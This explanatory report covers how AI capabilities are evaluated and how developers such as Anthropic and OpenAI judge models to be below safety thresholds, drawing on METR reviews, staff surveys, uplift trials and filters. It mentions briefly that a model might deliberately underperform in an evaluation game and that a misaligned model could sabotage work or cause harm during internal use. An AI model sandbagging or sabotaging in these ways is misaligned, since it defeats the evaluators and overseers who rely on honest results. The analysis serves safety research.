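Solvers choose between the right answer and three of the wrong ones. The selection and order of the options can affect the result, so each solver answers the same question many times with different options. It stops when the standard error of its success rate falls below five percentage points, which takes about 100 answers for a solver that is right half the time.

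In each of the game's 50 rounds, every model sets one question, and all the models answer it, including its author. The program must run without errors, and the question must differ enough from the author's earlier ones to stop a model from repeating one successful trick. The prompt offers points for valid questions and right answers, to encourage authors to write questions that they can answer and their rivals can't. The TrueSkill rating system then compares the models in pairs and estimates each one's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate.

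Claude Sonnet 4 finished well ahead of five other models. Gould and colleagues then tested whether questions written by weaker models could produce this result. Four weaker models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5) wrote all the questions, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 only answered them. The questions still separated the two stronger models, and the ranking barely changed when those two also wrote questions.

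Weaker models can do this because a model can write a loop that it can't follow and let the computer find the answer. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that a model that can run code will therefore find every question trivial. The game can compare models that work without tools, but it can't show what is beyond a model that has them. A safety test would need tasks that a computer can check but can't simply calculate, such as proofs in a formal language, which Gould and colleagues suggest.

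A model can also have a particular strength that its rank in the game doesn't show. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked below Sonnet 3.5, but it answered one question correctly every time, while Sonnet 3.5 never did.

### Do models know what they can't do?

To write a question at the limit of its own ability, a model has to predict where it will start to fail. The models in both experiments often predicted this badly.

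In SKATE, GPT-4o, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 began with questions that were too easy for them, while the other three models began with questions they couldn't answer. Most of the models came closer to the right level during the game, and both Sonnet models also learned to write questions that their rivals found harder. But Haiku 3.5 never wrote a valid question that it could answer more than 55% of the time. Gould and colleagues caution that their prompts may not have made the models play as intended, so a model that wrote poor questions might still be able to write better ones.

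In the trial by Marro and colleagues, a model had to approve its own work before submitting a question. GPT-3.5 produced a question it approved in 43 of the 44 areas, but other models proved that the question or its answer was faulty in 35 of those areas. For the four weaker models together, 80 of 175 approved questions (46%) were faulty, even though each model had up to five attempts per area.

None of the questions that the four leading models finally submitted failed in this way. These models may be much better at recognising their own mistakes, but most of their critics were weaker than they were and may have missed some faults. Asking models to state how likely they were to solve a given question would have been a cleaner test, but neither experiment included this.

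Designing a whole evaluation is harder than writing a question. For the November report by Kinniment and colleagues, METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

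These two findings are consistent if METR's bar was lower than the standard for an evaluation its staff would use. In that case, models have improved at this work within a year but can't yet take it over. The result also doesn't conflict with the successes in mathematics, because designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring, and a critic can rarely refute that decision with a counterexample. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends on such difficult-to-check tasks to remain hard to establish.

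### A ranking has no ceiling

Even a reliable ranking of models doesn't set an upper bound on what the best one can do. The hard tasks METR used showed that Claude Mythos 5 was generally better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but they didn't establish the limits of the newer model's abilities.

If a model wins every game against other models, its results give no finite estimate of its strength, just as a perfect score on an ordinary test gives none. Marro and colleagues get finite scores by adding the assumption that extreme values are unlikely, so the score of such a model would depend partly on that assumption.

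The other extreme is a question that no model can answer. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a benchmark can't distinguish a really bad model from an extremely bad one if both score zero. Similarly, a question that defeats all eight models doesn't show which of them came closest, or whether the next model will solve it. Other systems solved most of the First Proof problems about a month after every model in the screening had failed them.

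A ranking can sometimes extend an upper bound from one model to another. If an evaluator has good evidence that an older model can't do a dangerous task, and a new model does no better than the old one on closely related tasks, the evaluator also has evidence that the new model can't do the dangerous task. This may be enough for a small, cheap model, but it can't help with the highest-ranked model, whose limits matter most.

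The best model also has no stronger author to test it. Under the rules of Marro and colleagues, its own questions can't fill this gap, because a question stays in the game only if its author's answer survives criticism, so the model can apparently solve every question it contributes. In SKATE, the computer supplies the answer, so even the best model can write a question and then fail it. The refuter theorem likewise shows that a setter can use an algorithm's own answers to find its mistakes. But finding some mistakes is much easier than showing that a model can't do a whole kind of task.

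Adding more critics or authors helps only if they have different weaknesses. Suppose that three critics each catch 70% of the mistakes in a model's answers. All three will overlook only about 3% of the mistakes if their misses are independent, but 30% if they all miss the same ones. In the second case, adding more critics of the same kind won't help. The evaluator can't tell from the verdicts alone that the critics are missing the same mistakes, just as it can't tell when a judge shares the tested model's errors.

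The models that write the questions can share a blind spot too. Gould and colleagues note that all the models in a game might miss the same weakness, and their rule against similar questions doesn't guarantee variety. If no question tests for a weakness, the models look more capable than they are. For a safety decision, missing a dangerous ability is worse, because the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't have it.

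The evaluator also depends on the models trying, both when they write tasks and when they solve them. Gould and colleagues mention that a model might deliberately play badly early in the game. A model that did this throughout the game would get a low rank.

Marro and colleagues tested their method only in mathematics and warn against using it where critics can't prove an error by pointing to it. Even where critics can, the method is poorly suited to plans for dangerous work. One false step invalidates a proof until someone repairs it, and under the method's rules the solver loses. But people following a flawed plan for a weapon might notice the mistake in the laboratory and correct it, so proving that the plan contains an error doesn't show that the model's help was useless.

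## What do safety thresholds rest on when tests no longer rule a capability out?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model even when no test can show what the model can't do. The largest developers base this decision partly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's own policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards. To do without those safeguards, a company has to conclude that its model is below the threshold. Until recently, it could usually support that conclusion with a test the model had failed.

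### Who has to show what

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, covers novel weapons. The third threshold covers AI systems that people trust with sensitive work and that could plausibly sabotage it in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers automated research, which Anthropic currently judges by AI research alone. It will count this threshold as reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation.

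Above a threshold, the policy recommends that all developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm remains unlikely. Anthropic lists its own plans separately, and commits to following these recommendations only where it can be confident that its competitors are following them too. Its earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was stricter, describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. It welcomes the regular risk reports that the new policy requires, but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

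Under Anthropic's policy, nobody outside the company has to agree that a model is below a threshold. The company's own experts draft the assessment, and its chief executive and a designated officer approve it. An outside review is required only if the trust that helps govern the company asks for one, or if Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the published risk report omits important information. So if Anthropic decides that a model is below this threshold, only the trust can require an outside review. The policy also doesn't specify test results that would settle the matter, because Anthropic can't yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

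Other frameworks also leave the first judgment to the developer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in 2025, requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability, and during development if the capability is "Critical". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests that should alert the company before a model reaches one. Under the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, developers define their own risk tiers and explain to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. The code also calls for independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

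### From a failed test to a safe model

When a developer uses a test to show that its model is below a threshold, the argument has this form:

1. A dangerous task *T* requires an ability *A*.
2. The test measures *A*.
3. The model failed the test, although the evaluator elicited its abilities well.
4. So the model cannot do *T*.

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) quotes an example from Anthropic about hacking puzzles in which the player must exploit a flaw in a program. Anthropic argued that real systems are more complex, change quickly and resist repeated attacks, so a model that couldn't solve the puzzles would be unlikely to carry out attacks alone or to help experts much. On this argument, the puzzles could serve as "effective rule-out evaluations".

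The dangerous task may not require the tested ability. For example, an attacker who can't exploit a flaw in a program may trick an employee into revealing a password. Barnett and Thiergart warn that evaluators test only for the threats they have thought of. They suggest that a language model trained partly on genetic data might notice a biological threat that no human had foreseen. The people who use a model also bring their own abilities, so the model needs only the part of *A* that they lack.

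The test may also measure something other than *A*. A multiple-choice exam on virology shows whether a model recognises correct statements, but not whether it can guide someone through a failed experiment. The evaluator may also have elicited too little of the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart add that models can learn during a task from what they read, a difficulty that more careful prompting would not remove. A model that narrowly fails a test of every component skill might still acquire the missing skills while it works on the dangerous task.

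These doubts compound. If an evaluator is 90% sure of each of the three premises, and the premises are independent, they can be only 73% sure of all three. The other 27% is the chance that the model's failure on the test gives no good reason to think it can't do *T*, which is different from the chance that it can.

If the model passes the test, the developer can no longer use this argument to conclude that the model is safe. A pass doesn't show that the model is dangerous either, because *A* is necessary for *T* but may be far from sufficient. Developers whose tests are saturated are in this position, and they have to judge the model's safety on other grounds.

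Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can indicate the latest point at which a developer must act, but can't guarantee safety before that point. The timing matters most for models that might act on their own. A developer can test for misuse after training and before release, when outsiders don't yet have the model, but a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal use, before anyone has finished testing it. Barnett and Thiergart still consider test results useful as shared evidence that can help governments and companies agree to act.

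### What critics found in the published reports

By 2025, some published arguments that a model was below a safety threshold already lacked a test that the model had failed. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving beginners real help in making known biological weapons, and that such help would put them over its High threshold. Stein-Perlman examined the four biology tests that OpenAI reported for o3. OpenAI said that one was close to saturation, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed o3 below the threshold and did not explain why. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores, so readers couldn't tell how good a result would have worried the company.

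Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 on part of RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, for a version of Claude that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it. Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable but didn't explain why. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts.

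In one case, Anthropic had declared a biology test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out capabilities, but it didn't repeat the warning when it reported results for its next models. Stein-Perlman accepts that some of these decisions may have been better than the published summaries suggest. He asks companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which should take them little effort. More than a year later, Mowshowitz had the same question about Mythos 5.2.

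### How the decisions changed in 2026

| Date | Model | Threshold | Decision | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated AI research | Not reached | Survey of 16 staff |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Treated as reached | OpenAI could not rule it out |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Automated AI research | Not reached | Trend across models, METR's tests |
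| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Novel weapons (CB-2) | Not reached, "with some uncertainty" | Weaknesses that experts noticed |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Novel weapons (CB-2) | Not reached | Similar exercises with experts |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Automated AI research | Not reached, but "uncertain" | Not close to replacing the staff |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic's models as a group | Automated AI research | Reached | Expected progress of future models |

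Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The company asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five at first answered something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

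METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several weaknesses in this evidence. "Unlikely" was the lowest answer available and meant any chance below 50%, so all 16 could have ticked it while thinking the chance was 40%. Anthropic told staff in the questionnaire that their responses were a main input to the decision, and asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". It followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though METR saw only summaries of these conversations. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in its report, and dropped the point from an updated version.

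METR nevertheless agreed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) based this on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. But the absence of such reports only counted as evidence because the model had been in public use for months. That kind of evidence can show afterwards that a release was justified, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to release a model.

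METR also objected that ruling out full automation was not enough, because progress could still speed up dramatically if models did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. The July policy covers this case, since a doubling in the pace of progress is now enough to reach the threshold. The policy also makes the replacement test harder to meet, because the test now covers the entire research staff rather than the one entry-level researcher in the survey. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons among the changes since its previous report.

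For a weaker model, Anthropic could still rule out a capability by comparing the model with a stronger one. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the AI research threshold because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Stein-Perlman had criticised a similar comparison between two earlier models, since a model can be weaker than a possibly dangerous one and still be dangerous. The comparison works better here because Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold. But it depends on that judgment, which rested on trends and METR's tests.

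By August, Anthropic's task-based evaluations of AI research had begun to "saturate", and Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had lowered its confidence in its own assessment. Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two in the private version of its report, and said it was "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

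Under the policy's definition of "doubling", if better algorithms and more computation together multiply a model's effective computation by 9 in a normal year, they multiply it by 81 in a year at double pace. To check for doubling, METR compared progress since October 2025 with the earlier rate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The doubling threshold lies well inside both ranges, so the measurement can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

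People who had seen much the same evidence therefore disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had by mid-July, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed it by November. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

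Anthropic settled the question with a forecast. On 9 November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing from the next day in which Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on the performance of its current models. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second a trend, and the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. A forecast avoids that delay, but outsiders can't check this one because the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much they will speed up progress,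 or when.

In biology, Anthropic continued to rule out the higher threshold, even though participants in its November exercises had relied heavily on Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the decision on Mythos 5.1, noted that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8.

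In early 2026, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity predicted that if progress kept its pace, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models. The researcher expected that people could build harder tests, but at rising cost. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and probably cost more than a million dollars.

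Anthropic's research tests are saturated, which suggests that this forecast is on course. Some benchmarks from 2026 will probably still be unsolved in mid-2027, since the best models fail nearly all problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*. But a model doesn't need to settle an Erdős conjecture to help with a weapon, so failing to settle one would not rule out that capability. If a model does have a dangerous capability, no accurate test will rule it out.

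### Measuring what people can do with a model

Researchers can avoid part of the rule-out argument by testing people instead of the model. In an uplift trial, they randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, then compare the results. This measures the model's effect on real work, including whatever the participants contribute.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly change how many completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence about practical help than any written exam, and it shows that models that beat experts on written tests may still do little for a beginner in the laboratory.

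However, a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the model had no effect. Suppose 150 novices are split evenly into two groups, only one of which can use a model, and 20% of those without it succeed. The model would have to raise the success rate to about 41% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect. If the model makes novices 1.5 times as likely to succeed, raising the rate to 30%, the trial will miss the effect about 70% of the time. Researchers need many more participants to rule out a modest effect.

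These trials also take months. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026, the month Anthropic had to decide about Opus 4.6. A developer that waited for a new trial before each release would fall far behind its competitors, but relying on an old trial means assuming that newer models are no more helpful than the ones tested.

CB-2 is even harder to test this way. It concerns specialists who, according to the policy, may number only in the hundreds worldwide. That is too few for a large trial, even if many volunteered. Anthropic also defines the threshold relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the control group would have to work without newer models. And nobody could responsibly let either group finish the weapon.

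### Asking the people who use it

A staff survey is much faster and cheaper. Anthropic's researchers use its models every day, on tasks longer and messier than any benchmark, and may notice weaknesses that a test would miss. METR thinks such surveys could be more informative with more respondents, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%. But METR's trials of AI's effect on programmers have made it sceptical that people can judge that effect accurately. Outsiders may also distrust a company's poll of its own employees.

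Survey answers can be wrong in either direction. METR worried that the Opus 4.6 survey encouraged people to understate what the model could do. After Anthropic reported that Mythos made its staff about four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised the opposite concern, that the figure was too high. On a straightforward reading, it means that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four hours for every hour they work now, without harming their health or output. The post describes that as very unlikely.

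More recently, staff have informally reported a twelvefold gain from internal models. Cotra compares this with a rough estimate of the gain needed to double the pace of progress:

- Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computation. If computation grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast.
- Improving algorithms takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up the work alone has only a square-root effect, so the work has to go about four to nine times as fast.
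- Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

The agreement with twelve is striking, but each step rests on an assumption, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. The estimate shows that a large reported gain is compatible with a doubling, but not that the reports are right. Either figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

### Letting outsiders in

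METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went much further than a survey. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

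This takes little effort compared with creating 50 new long tasks, and it can reveal what the models have already changed inside the company, which no benchmark can. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. Even assessors with full access have to infer what would have happened without AI.

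The public can check even less, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors speed up. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed what it had to leave out, but readers can't redo the reasoning and have to trust METR's competence and independence.

Other outside reviews have been shallower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing and changed none of the conclusions. METR hopes to limit such rights to the removal of confidential information. When a review is compulsory, the policy requires reviewers who have no financial interest in Anthropic and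 have incentives to be candid. They should comment within 30 days, which is long enough to find gaps in a report but much less time than METR spent investigating the company itself.

### Acting as if the threshold were crossed

A developer can also stop trying to prove that a model is below a threshold and apply the safeguards anyway. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex. In 2025, Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4, which it thought might be able to help with known biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 states that the model has this ability. If Anthropic had waited for proof, people could have used models with this ability before the safeguards were in place.

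Filtering requests on risky topics is the most attractive option for a weaker evaluator because it takes effect at once and requires no trial or measurement of the model's limits. However, it inconveniences users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when someone asks Fable 5 about certain risky topics, a weaker model answers instead. The company set these filters cautiously, so they sometimes caught harmless requests, but on average they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

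Dangerous requests are probably very rare, so even a low blocking rate interrupts many harmless sessions. If one session in 100,000 is dangerous and the filters stop 1% of all sessions, they stop about 1,000 sessions for every dangerous one they could catch. Two months later, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut the number of blocks in biology by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It still blocked sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology, including work that could lead to vaccines and antidotes. Biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos, which has fewer restrictions, but a student or a small laboratory may find it hard to qualify.

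If a model turns out to be harmless, all these safeguards were unnecessary, and a developer that treats every model as dangerous may never find out. This objection is serious where safeguards block useful work, but weaker where they mainly protect the developer's systems from theft, which affects users little.

Precaution also works only if the safeguards work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers Anthropic's disclosure in August that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, even though Anthropic had classified the models as needing protection. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the disclosure, notes that the company then retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known weapons, though to no higher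 than "low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts that it could have kept to itself.

Even when a company uses filters as a precaution, someone has to show that attackers can't get round them. This claim replaces the claim that the model lacks an ability, and evaluators again support it with failed attempts. Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, meaning a way to make the model ignore its most important restrictions. A mistake about filters is easier to correct, because a company can watch for attacks and repair a filter within days, whereas it can't remove an ability from a model whose parameters someone has already stolen.

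For the most advanced models, adequate safeguards may not exist yet. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers protect models even against leading states once those models can greatly accelerate AI research. The company plans ambitious research towards such protection but doesn't promise to achieve it. When it announced in November that it had reached this threshold, it said it was still "evaluating the implications". Treating a model as dangerous does little good if nobody knows how to make it safe, and the developer can then only hold it back.

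Three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". A release pause keeps new models away from most criminals, but it does not by itself address the risk behind the AI research threshold, because models that the company uses in its own work can speed up research even if no one else has access to them.
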